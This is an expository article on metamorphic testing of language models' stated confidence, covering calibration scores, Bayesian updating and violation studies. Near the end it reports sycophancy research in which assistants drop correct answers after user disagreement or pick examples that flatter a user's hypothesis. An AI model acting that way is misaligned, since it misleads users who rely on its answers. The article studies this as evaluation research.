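# Metamorphic testing of a language model's stated confidence when a conversation changes but the evidence does not

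## What stated confidence is and why a single number is hard to check

A language model's stated confidence, which researchers also call verbalized confidence, is the probability or rating it gives, in its own words, for an answer or a claim. People use it to decide whether to rely on an answer, and automated systems use it to decide whether to act, stop or ask a human. One way to check it is metamorphic testing, in which a tester runs the model on a conversation, changes the conversation in a way that adds no evidence, runs the model again and compares the two confidences.

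Suppose a user asks a model what year the Suez Canal opened, and the model answers 1869 and states 80% confidence. The user asks again, and the model gives the same answer but states 70% confidence. A reader can check in an encyclopedia that 1869 is correct, but can't look up how confident the model should have been.

### Asking a model how sure it is

Researchers usually get a model to state its confidence by adding a request to the prompt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) follows each four-option question with a request for a letter and a number from 0 to 100, where 25 stands for a pure guess. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) asks for a probability on every option and rescales the numbers if they do not add up to 1. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero,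 Mager and von der Wense, 2026) instead offers seven verbal ratings, from "very low" to "very high", and spaces them evenly between 0 and 1. The experimenters chose that spacing, so results from verbal ratings depend partly on how the words are converted to numbers.

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 to answer arithmetic problems and state its confidence as a percentage or a word. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that chat models could do something similar without special training, though the wording of the request mattered greatly. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses and a probability for each, instead of one guess, cut the calibration error (defined below) on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065. A stated confidence therefore always depends on the prompt used to obtain it.

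Models also tend to state confidence in coarse steps. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that most stated confidences lay between 80% and 100% and were multiples of 5. On one test by Michael and colleagues, chat models gave round numbers 91% of the time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did so 61% of the time. A drop from 80% to 70% may therefore be only one or two steps on the scale the model actually uses.

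### Other signals of confidence

Experiments on stated confidence often measure three other signals beside it.

Sequence likelihood is the probability a model assigns to its whole answer. The model writes in small units called tokens, and the likelihood is the product of each token's probability given the text before it. Each extra token makes the product smaller, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. Lin and colleagues pointed out that the result still describes a string of text rather than a fact. A model may put all its probability on answers that say the canal opened in 1869 but divide it among "1869", "in 1869" and "It opened in 1869", so each looks uncertain.

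P(True) avoids that difficulty. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had a model answer a question, then showed it the question with its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True", whichever option it then writes. Reading it directly requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

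The third signal is agreement among repeated samples, or self-consistency. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of independently sampled answers that match the answer in question. If 14 of 20 samples give 1869, the confidence in 1869 is 0.7. This measures how steady the model's answers are, so a model that has firmly learned a wrong date will give it in all 20 samples and get a confidence of 1.0.

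Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating token probabilities and stated confidence as interchangeable, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Later sections describe experiments in which the two disagree. Stated confidence matters in its own right because it is usually the only confidence signal available to users and to programs that act on a model's text.

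### Calibration, with ten answers

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its answers are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Two scores are common for evaluating confidence, and ten invented answers are enough to show how to calculate both.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Correct? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
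| 2 | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| 3 | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| 4 | 80% | yes | 0.04 |
| 5 | 80% | no | 0.64 |
| 6 | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| 7 | 60% | yes | 0.16 |
| 8 | 60% | no | 0.36 |
| 9 | 60% | no | 0.36 |
| 10 | 60% | no | 0.36 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

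Four out of five answers in the 80% bin are right, so the gap is zero. Two out of five are right in the 60% bin, so the gap is 0.2. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last column of the table adds up to 2.20, so the score is 0.22. Lower is better for both measures.

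ECE and the Brier score can rank models differently. Six of the ten answers are correct, so a model that gave 60% to every answer would have an ECE of zero, even though its confidence would not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would be 0.24, slightly worse than 0.22. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting the probability it actually holds.

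Researchers often also report the AUROC, which measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and the ten answers above have an AUROC of about 0.71.

A confidence method can score well on all three measures and still give right and wrong answers to the same question identical confidence. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and tested a method that set its confidence by each question's known difficulty, regardless of the answer. Its ECE was 0.01, its Brier score 0.17 and its AUROC 0.83.

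### How well calibrated models are now

Stated confidence is still too high on average, though by how much depends heavily on the model and the task. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. The excess was largest on hard tasks, while most of the models were underconfident on easy ones.

*ConfidenceBench* covers somewhat newer models and finds that they differ widely. A model that guessed at random among four options and always gave 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst at 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105.

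Changes in calibration error over time are hard to interpret. The leaderboard of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, reports a variant of ECE that squares the gaps before averaging and then takes the root. When the test came out in early 2025, errors were above 80 points and accuracy was below 10%. In late 2026 the most accurate model on the leaderboard gets 54.8% of the questions right, with an error of 39 points. A model that gave 94% confidence to every answer and got 55% right would also have an error of 39, so the improvement could come entirely from better answers. The runner-up is stronger evidence that stated confidence has improved, because with 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, its average confidence cannot have been above about 67%.

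On research problems, a model's stated confidence can far exceed its success rate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Across the 87 problems in the main analysis, its mean stated probability was 0.617, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Some of this gap probably comes from the design, since picking problems by the model's own estimates favors the ones it has overestimated. The model still tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it solved than to those it didn't, with an AUROC of 0.714.

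One known cause of poor calibration is the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) before and after that training. Calibration was worse afterwards, whether they read token probabilities or asked for a percentage. The models may also contain better information than they express. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with probabilities from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. These were close to the true accuracy and separated right from wrong answers better than the stated numbers did.

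Training a model to predict its own accuracy helps, within limits. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this with ten open-weight models in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence followed accuracy. On other questions, it followed the consistency of the model's answers, so it could still be high for a mistake that the model makes every time.

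### Why one number resists marking

All of these scores need an answer key, which can take a lot of work to produce. Khaitan and colleagues had to exclude 13 of their original 100 conjectures because earlier work had already settled them or the problem statements were faulty. They then backed the solutions with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

An answer key doesn't show whether the stated confidence on a single question was right either, because calibration is a property of a group of answers. Answer 5 in the table was wrong at 80%, but this isn't evidence of overconfidence on its own. A calibrated model should be wrong on one in five of its 80% answers, and this bin has exactly one wrong answer in five. The bin's perfect agreement also doesn't prove that 80% was the best number for any answer in it, since a model that gave 100% to answers 1 to 4 and 0% to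 answer 5 would agree with the outcomes just as well.

The Brier score gives each answer a figure, but it encourages honest probabilities only on average. On a single question, the figure mostly reflects whether the answer was right. For the correct Suez Canal date, 80% confidence scores 0.04 and 70% scores 0.09, where lower is better. Confidence of 100% would score better than either, even if the model had guessed the date at random.

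A single stated confidence can be checked for the few questions where the actual probability is known. In a test built by Michael and colleagues, the model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within a certain number of years. The actual probability for each guess comes from United States life tables. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the actual probability was 9.6%.

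### How far evidence should move a probability

Probability theory has more to offer on changes in confidence than on its starting level. The rule for updating a probability, Bayes' rule, is simplest in terms of odds: the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% means odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, or four to one. The rule is then

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

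The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the model assigns 80% probability to the date 1869 and then receives a handbook that gives the same date. Suppose also that such a handbook would print 1869 with probability 0.9 if the date is correct and 0.3 if it is not, because popular errors get copied. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 raises them from 4 to 12, and the probability from 80% to 12/13, or about 92%.

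Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a claim are the natural logarithm of its odds. In the handbook example, they start at 1.39, the evidence adds 1.10 (the logarithm of 3), and they end at 2.48, with all three figures rounded. Equal steps in log-odds represent equal amounts of evidence, but equal steps in percentage points do not. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, going from 80% to 90% adds 0.81, and going just one point from 98% to 99% adds 0.70. At 100% the odds are infinite, and no finite likelihood ratio can bring them down.

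An observation that is equally probable whether the claim is true or false has a likelihood ratio of 1. It multiplies the odds by 1, so the confidence should not change.

Lowering confidence that the canal opened in 1869 from 80% to 70% means lowering the odds from 4 to 7/3. Only evidence with a likelihood ratio of 7/12 would justify that change, which means evidence about 1.7 times as likely if the canal did not open in 1869 as if it did. If repeating the question provided no such evidence, 80% and 70% cannot both be the right probability for the same claim, and a tester can establish this without knowing when the canal opened. Xia and colleagues' measures also need no correct answers, because they compare a model's confidences with one another. In software testing, a rule about how the outputs of related runs must compare is called a metamorphic relation, and programmers rely on such rules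 when they cannot check any single output.

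## How metamorphic testing works

A tester needs a way to tell whether a program's output is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. It can be a table of known values, a second program that does the same job or a person who reads the output. The oracle problem is that testers often have no oracle, or that using one on thousands of outputs would be impractical. For example, when a booking website lists 1,671 hotels in Sydney, its developers can't easily find out whether the list is complete. Testers face the same problem when they check a language model's stated confidence.

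T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed a way to test programs despite this problem in a 1998 technical report from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. If the tester repeats the hotel search with a price limit, every hotel on the new list should also be on the old one. A hotel that appears only on the new list reveals a fault, even though the tester still doesn't know the complete list.

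### An example with sines

Suppose a programmer runs a new sine program on x = 1.234 radians without knowing the correct answer. Because sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, the programmer can run the program again on π − 1.234, which is about 1.9076. The two outputs should agree apart from rounding.

The sine of x is the sum of an infinite series that begins x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. Suppose the program stops too early, after these three terms. It returns 0.9447 for 1.234 and 0.9612 for 1.9076. These outputs should be equal, and the gap is much too large to be a rounding error, so the program is faulty. The comparison doesn't show which output is wrong, but in this case both are, because the true value is about 0.9438.

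A useless program that returned 0.5 for every input would also satisfy the relation. A second relation, sin(−x) = −sin(x), would catch it, since 0.5 is not −0.5. But the program with the short series would pass this test, because each term in the series changes sign when x does. Testers therefore usually check several relations.

### Definition and procedure

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the traditional definition. A metamorphic relation for a program f involves at least two inputs and has the form

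Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Here Rᵢ is the input relation, Rₒ is the output relation, and the arrow means that Rₒ must hold whenever Rᵢ does. In the sine example, x₂ = π − x₁ implies f(x₂) = f(x₁). A violation occurs when the input relation holds but the output relation doesn't. If the tester changes the input in a way that breaks the input relation, a difference between the outputs is not evidence of a fault.

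*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, including Chen (2026), gives a broader definition that lets the second input depend on the first output. Tests on conversations often need this, because a tester must know a model's answer before asking the model about it again.

LLMORPH, a testing tool for language models, shows the procedure in practice. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, describe a test of GPT-4o that goes as follows:

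1. Choose a source case, the original input. Here it is a sentence explaining that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, with a question about which geological features glaciers form. The instructions tell the model to use only this information and to write "unknown" if it can't answer.
2. Transform the source case into a follow-up case. LLMORPH adds random spaces to the text.
3. Run the model on both cases with the same instructions.
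4. Compare the outputs. Extra spaces should not affect the answer, so the two answers should match.

GPT-4o answered "unknown" in the source case and "cirque" in the follow-up case, which violated the metamorphic relation. "Unknown" was correct because the sentence gives only the name of the place where glaciers form, but LLMORPH could detect the fault without the correct answer.

The same four steps work for stated confidence. The tester includes a request for the model's confidence in the instructions and has to word it identically in both runs, because the wording can change the number the model gives.

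### Relations for stated confidence

Let c₁ be a model's stated confidence that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, and c₂ its confidence in the same claim after the conversation changes. The simplest relation, called an invariance relation, requires the two to be equal. For example, c₂ should equal c₁ if the change only adds spaces between words. Invariance relations are also the most common kind among the 191 relations that Cho and colleagues collected from earlier work on language software.

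Other relations require a change in a known direction. In one from the same collection, turning a period into an exclamation mark should strengthen a review's sentiment. For stated confidence, a tester could add the handbook from the previous section, which gives the date as 1869. Its likelihood ratio is above 1, so the relation is c₂ > c₁. This is a sensitivity test, a paired test in which the evidence or the answer changes, so the confidence should change too.

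It is also possible to demand equal changes in two pairs of runs. Suppose there is a letter that gives the date 1869 too, and that the letter and the handbook are independent (neither copied the other, and they share no source). The tester measures the effect of the handbook twice, once without the letter in the conversation and once with it. If the handbook has a likelihood ratio of 3, as before, the letter has one of 2 and the model starts at 80%, correct updating gives these confidences:

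| | Without the letter | With the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handbook | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| After the handbook | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| Change in percentage points | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Change in log-odds | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Writing L(c) for the log-odds of a confidence, and c₃ and c₄ for the confidences before and after the handbook when the letter is present, the relation is

L(c₂) − L(c₁) = L(c₄) − L(c₃)

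The tester only needs to know that the handbook's likelihood ratio is the same in both pairs, not that it is 3. The tester has to compare changes in log-odds, because even a perfect reasoner's confidence would change by different amounts in percentage points.

Relations of this last kind seem rare. The nearest example in the survey by Zheng and colleagues comes from tax software, where testers compare how fast the tax changes across taxpayers with different profiles. The collection of 191 includes a similar but weaker relation: if one text is more positive than another, adding a random sentence to both should not reverse their order.

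### From classifiers to language models

Metamorphic testing was first used on ordinary software. By 2011 Xie and colleagues were using it on machine learning classifiers, which learn from examples how to sort inputs into categories. A tester may not know the right category for a new input, but does know that renaming the categories in the training examples should rename the predictions to match and change nothing else.

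Work on language came later. Cho and colleagues searched for papers published between 1998 and June 2024 and found none before 2018 that met their criteria. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues introduced CheckList, a set of tests for language software that includes "invariance" tests, where the output should stay the same, and "directional expectation" tests, where it should change in a known way. Interest grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT. Of the 93 studies in the 2026 survey, 70 apply metamorphic testing to language models and 34 use language models to automate the testing; some do both.

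In one of the largest studies, Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of the 191 relations in LLMORPH and ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open-weight model. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence followed from another, rated sentiment and identified how two things in a text were related. On average, 18% of tests found a violation. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2, but it varied much more between relations, from almost 0% to 80%. Violations occurred in 17% of tests that paraphrased the text and 11% of tests that added an unrelated sentence.

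These models are now old, but newer ones still fail tests of this kind. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on logic problems. Each problem gives some premises and a conclusion, which the model must label true, false or unknown. The transformations come from first-order logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "all", "some" and "not". For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", which is logically equivalent. The software rewrites the formula behind a sentence, and a language model then translates the new formula into English.

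Over 3,091 pairs of problems, the share of violations ranged from 20.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 29.4% for DeepSeek Reasoner. It also depended on what the transformation altered:

| Part of the problem altered | Example | Average violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Adding a double negation | 33.8% |
| Names | Replacing "social media application" with "P" throughout | 33.1% |
| Logical form of a statement | Turning "if A then B" into "not A, or B" | 24.8% |
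| Set of premises | Reordering or repeating premises, or adding an irrelevant one | 16.3% |

The changes to the premises are the most relevant to confidence in a conversation, because evidence there may also be reordered, repeated or mixed with irrelevant remarks. These changes caused the fewest violations, but every model changed its answer in more than 10% of the pairs with changed premises.

### False alarms

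A violation counts against the model only if the transformation preserved what it was supposed to preserve. A tester checking a sine function can calculate π − x as precisely as necessary, but transforming text may change its meaning, and then a different answer may be correct.

Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. They checked three from each combination of model, task and relation, so the 62% doesn't estimate the share of real faults among all violations, most of which come from the relations that fail often. They found that the share of false alarms varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of translation programs and other language software had found rates between 0% and 57%, so language models don't seem to have made the problem much worse.

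The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty transformation. One relation adds spelling mistakes that a good model should be able to handle, but it changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?" Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. LLMORPH uses a small language model to check whether two free-text answers mean the same thing, and it sometimes failed to match "unknown" with another phrase for the same answer. In questions about how two people were related, it could count "son" and "successor" as a contradiction when both were correct. Tests of stated confidence largely avoid this second problem because numbers are easy to compare.

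Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, try to reduce false alarms by multiplying each relation's failure rate by a score for how similar the altered text is to the original. In their example, a series of deletions turns "Nothing - All good for purpose" into "Nohin! - All od fr purpe". A relation that produced such texts might have a failure rate of 0.68 but a similarity of only 0.11, for a weighted rate of 0.07. A gentler relation with a failure rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87 would rank higher, at 0.29. This helps to rank relations that damage the text lower, but similarity is a rough guide to meaning, since changing 1869 to 1896 changes what a sentence says while leaving it looking much the same.

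Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, filter out suspect cases instead. They tested small classifiers, and one of their methods deletes the word that most influences the classifier's decision. On movie reviews, this changed the decision of one classifier, DistilBERT, in 17.6% of cases. The rate fell to 1.7% when they kept only the altered texts that passed two automatic checks, one for whether the original and altered texts imply each other and one for whether the altered text is fluent.

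Most of the apparent failures were therefore doubtful, but the drop probably overstates the number of false alarms. In a sample covering several methods, human judges thought that 66 of the 108 texts rejected by the meaning check still deserved their original label. The filter can also be too lenient. One of the paper's own examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and its scores are good enough to pass both checks. A classifier could reasonably switch from positive to negative on that sentence.

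Starting from logic appears to work better. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check a random sample of 360 violations for altered problems that no longer matched the intended formula. People then reviewed the 54 cases it flagged. They confirmed four changes of meaning and found one case where the software had misread a model's answer, for a false alarm rate of 1.4%. The true rate may be higher, since people checked only the flagged cases, but 1.4% is far below the rates for looser transformations.

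The same group has since released its software, which also lets users add their own relations. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026) describes how the software screens them. It applies the new transformation to five sample problems and uses Z3, an automatic theorem prover, to check whether each result is logically equivalent to the original. The software rejects the relation if any result fails, but passing all five doesn't prove that the relation is valid in general. Z3 also checks only the formulas, so a separate language model has to judge whether the English sentences match them.

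This kind of rigor is hard to apply to most questions about confidence. Logic can guarantee that two sets of premises support the same conclusions, but it doesn't determine how probable it is that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. Some logical transformations, such as replacing "the Suez Canal" with "object A", would even be wrong here, because the model could no longer use what it had learned about the canal and its confidence should fall.

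### What a violation proves

If the relation is valid and the program always gives the same output for the same input, a violation proves that at least one of the runs is faulty. It doesn't identify which one, as the sine example showed.

Language models complicate this because their answers can vary even when the input stays the same. One of the 36 relations that Cho and colleagues ran submits the same input again and requires an equivalent answer. It failed in 10% of 11,206 tests, either because the model's answer had changed or because the software did not recognize two wordings as the same answer. The relation that adds an unrelated sentence failed only slightly more often, at 11%. Much of that 11% may therefore have nothing to do with the added sentence, though the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the relations covered somewhat different mixes of tasks.

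The researchers also reran 99,099 tests that had found violations, nine more times each. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 62% failed in at least six. They conclude that random variation is not a major concern. That seems reasonable for finding inputs that often cause trouble, but it is too optimistic for measuring the effect of a particular change, because 38% of the tests failed in five or fewer runs. Zheng and colleagues recommend repeating each test and comparing the distributions of outputs. A later section describes how to do this for confidence.

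### What a pass leaves open

A model that makes the same mistake twice passes an equality test. Cho and colleagues could measure how often this happened because they had correct answers for their source cases, although the tests did not use those answers. The percentages below are rounded, so they add up to slightly more than 100%.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test passed | 53% | 27% |
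| Test found a violation | 11% | 10% |

Nearly three quarters of the tests with a wrong source answer passed. But 11% of all tests found a violation even though the source answer was right, and an ordinary benchmark would have missed these violations.

A model with a lower violation rate isn't necessarily better. When Zhou and colleagues asked DeepSeek Reasoner for an answer without telling it to reason step by step, it violated 20.7% of the relations and got 61.8% of the source problems right. When told to reason step by step, it got 72.4% right but violated 29.4% of the relations. The test can't detect errors when the model gets both problems in a pair wrong without violating the relation. The share of such pairs fell from 29.4% to 13.9%, as many of these errors either disappeared or became inconsistent enough to detect.

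In the extreme case, a model always states 90% confidence. It passes every test that requires confidence to stay the same, and every test that requires equal changes in two pairs, because both changes are zero. Only a relation that requires confidence to change, such as the one with the handbook, can detect this failure.

### When the output is a probability

Most of this research compares answers or labels, but comparing probabilities can reveal smaller effects. Suppose a model answers "true" whenever it gives a claim a probability above 50%. A fall in its confidence from 99% to 51% leaves the label unchanged, while a fall from 51% to 49% reverses it. A test that compares labels would detect the second change but miss the first, which is far larger.

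The size of a violation also becomes informative. The change in stated confidence about the same claim between the source case and the follow-up case is called drift. Suppose the evidence is the same in both, so that a single probability r would be right for both. Whatever r is,

|c₁ − r| + |c₂ − r| ≥ |c₁ − c₂|

so at least one of the two confidences must be wrong by at least half the drift. If a model says 80% and then 70%, one of its answers is at least 5 percentage points off. A test of labels can show that an error exists, but this shows how large it must be at a minimum.

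The two confidences must be about the same claim. If the model answers 1869 with 80% confidence in one run and 1896 with 80% confidence in the other, the numbers match, but its confidence in 1869 has almost certainly fallen. The tester can avoid this problem by asking in both runs how likely it is that the canal opened in 1869.

Exact equality is also too strict for a noisy number, so the tester must allow some tolerance. By default, Cho and colleagues treat two numbers as equal if they are within 0.1 of each other. The same tolerance applied to probabilities would let a rise from 89% to 99% pass, which only evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 12 would justify.

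Testing probabilities also requires a stricter transformation than testing labels. Zheng and colleagues illustrate metamorphic testing with a program that labels reviews as positive, neutral or negative. Changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should leave the label unchanged. But if the program scored how positive the review is, the score should rise. Cho and colleagues point out the same difficulty with "great" and "superb". Likewise, if a tester changes "the handbook suggests 1869" to "the handbook confirms 1869", the best answer is still 1869, but a model could reasonably become more confident in it. An invariance relation for confidence is therefore valid only if the transformation preserves the strength of the evidence as well as the answer.

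## When a change in a conversation carries no evidence

Preserving the strength of the evidence has an exact meaning in probability theory. Let C be the claim that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, M a change to the conversation, such as an added message, and K everything else the model knows, including the rest of the conversation. The likelihood ratio of the change is P(M | C, K) / P(M | not C, K), and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds of C where they were. The change is therefore evidence-free exactly when

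P(M | C, K) = P(M | not C, K)

In words, the change is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, given everything else known.

The last four words matter because a remark that is irrelevant on its own can be relevant in context. In the earlier example, a handbook raised a model's confidence from 80% to 92%, with a 0.9 probability of printing 1869 if that date was right and 0.3 if it was wrong. Suppose the 0.3 arises because a third of handbooks copy popular dates without checking, while the others never print a wrong date. A user now adds that this handbook is one of the copiers, and the user would always mention this if it were true.

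On its own, the remark has nothing to do with the canal. But the handbook is already in the conversation, and only a copier would have printed 1869 if that date were wrong. The remark therefore has a probability of 1 if the date is wrong and 1/3 if it is right. The likelihood ratio of 1/3 lowers the odds from 12 back to 4 and the confidence back to 80%. Context can also make evidence irrelevant. A second copy of the same handbook has a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own, but of 1 once the first copy is in the conversation.

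### What a message says and why someone sent it

The relevant likelihood ratio is the one for receiving a message, which can differ from the one for what the message says. The standard illustration is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, each equally likely, and goats are behind the other two. A contestant picks door 1. The host knows where the car is and always opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, choosing at random if both hide goats. This time he opens door 3. How likely is it now that the car is behind door 1?

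| What the contestant takes as the evidence | Probability if the car is behind door 1 | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability of door 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car is not behind door 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| The host opened door 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |

The second row gives the correct answer, because it describes everything the contestant saw. The host's action is evidence-free for the claim that the car is behind door 1. For the claim that it is behind door 2, the same action has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises its probability from 1/3 to 2/3, which is why the contestant should switch. The result also depends on the host's habits. If he opened door 3 whenever he could, both rows would give 1/2.

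*Updating Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) discusses the general rule. Updating only on a message's content gives the right answer when the message is equally likely in every situation where that content is true. The content of a message such as "What year did the canal open?" is compatible with every situation, so the rule reduces to the criterion above that the message carries no evidence if people are equally likely to send it in every situation.

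The statistician Glenn Shafer has argued since 1985 that updating on information is legitimate only if a protocol specifies what one might learn at each step and includes that information among the possibilities. In *Comment*, Shafer (2021) argues that a protocol is still required under the common alternative of using all the evidence, including the fact of having learned it, because the reasoner needs a probability for each thing it might have been told. He adds that often nobody can supply a protocol. For a conversation, the protocol would include how often users send a given message after a correct answer and after a wrong one.

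Suppose people repeat their question after 35% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. A repeated question then has a likelihood ratio of 7/12 for the answer being correct, even though it contains no new fact. This ratio lowers a confidence of 80% to 70%, so the model that made this change when a user asked again about the canal may have been right to do so.

How a message was produced can also cancel the evidence its content seems to provide. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot a hypothesis and gets back examples that the chatbot picked because they fit it. A user who takes them for a random sample becomes more confident with each one, although they contain no information about whether the hypothesis is true. An assistant asked for books that date the canal to 1869 may likewise list three. If it could have found three such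 books whatever the true year, the list has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A message that states an opinion may carry evidence, because the person may know something. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring how far models give in to users, treats a user's stated belief as new evidence and, as a control, attributes the belief to a third party instead. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise counts a shift toward the user's view as a fault only to the extent that it exceeds what the view is worth as evidence. A tester who adds "I think it was 1896" can therefore require only that the model's confidence in 1869 not fall too far, and setting that limit requires an estimate of how reliable the user is.

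### Three conditions for a valid test

A test that requires equal confidence in two runs is valid only if the model rates the same claim with the same background information in both, and the change between runs does not depend on whether the claim is true.

The claim being rated often changes because models usually rate the answer they have just given. As the previous section showed, this can hide a real fall in confidence. It can also make confidence appear to fall when it has not. Suppose a model's probabilities are 50% for 1869 and 30% for 1859 in both runs, and it picks its answer at random in proportion to those probabilities. It might answer 1869 in the source case and state 50%, then answer 1859 in the follow-up case and state 30%. The stated number drops by 20 points, but the model's confidence in each date has not changed.

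A tester can avoid this problem by asking about 1869 in both runs. A tester who has only old transcripts can sometimes still work out a minimum drift, provided the model's probabilities for competing answers don't add up to more than 100%. If the model gives 1869 with 80% confidence and then 1896 with 80%, at most 20% is left for 1869, so its confidence in 1869 has fallen by at least 60 percentage points. A switch from 1869 at 50% to 1859 at 30% doesn't establish any drift, because up to 70% is left for 1869 and the model's confidence in it could still be 50%.

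Added turns can change what a claim means even if its wording stays the same. If they are about the Panama Canal, "How likely is it that the canal opened in 1869?" may no longer be a question about the Suez Canal.

Background information includes the instructions, the documents in the conversation and anything the model can look up. Web search can make a large difference. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave models statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked which of four confidence levels the panel's experts had assigned to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right level for 48.7% of the statements without search and 89.3% with it. Two runs with search may bring up different pages, so a tester should turn search off or supply the same results to both. Information can also disappear,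 for example when a conversation grows longer than the model can process at once and the software drops the beginning.

The tester can keep the change independent of the truth by choosing it before seeing any answers and applying it to every case. Repeating the question only after wrong answers would break that independence. Using follow-up messages written by a language model that can see the answer key might also break it, because the wording could give hints.

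Even when a tester follows this procedure, the model has no information about it. The model may therefore treat a repeated question as coming from an ordinary user, who would be more likely to repeat it after a wrong answer. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes a similar point about experiments by Sharma and colleagues, in which assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers after a user disagreed. These experiments don't show that every changed answer was irrational, because they don't establish what information the disagreement gave the assistant.

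This defense could excuse too much. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) prove that some people who appear to violate Bayes' rule can be described as following it while unsure how their information came about. They use this to explain several well-known biases. A tester could explain away much of a model's drift in the same way, by assuming the model had suitable beliefs about why users send messages.

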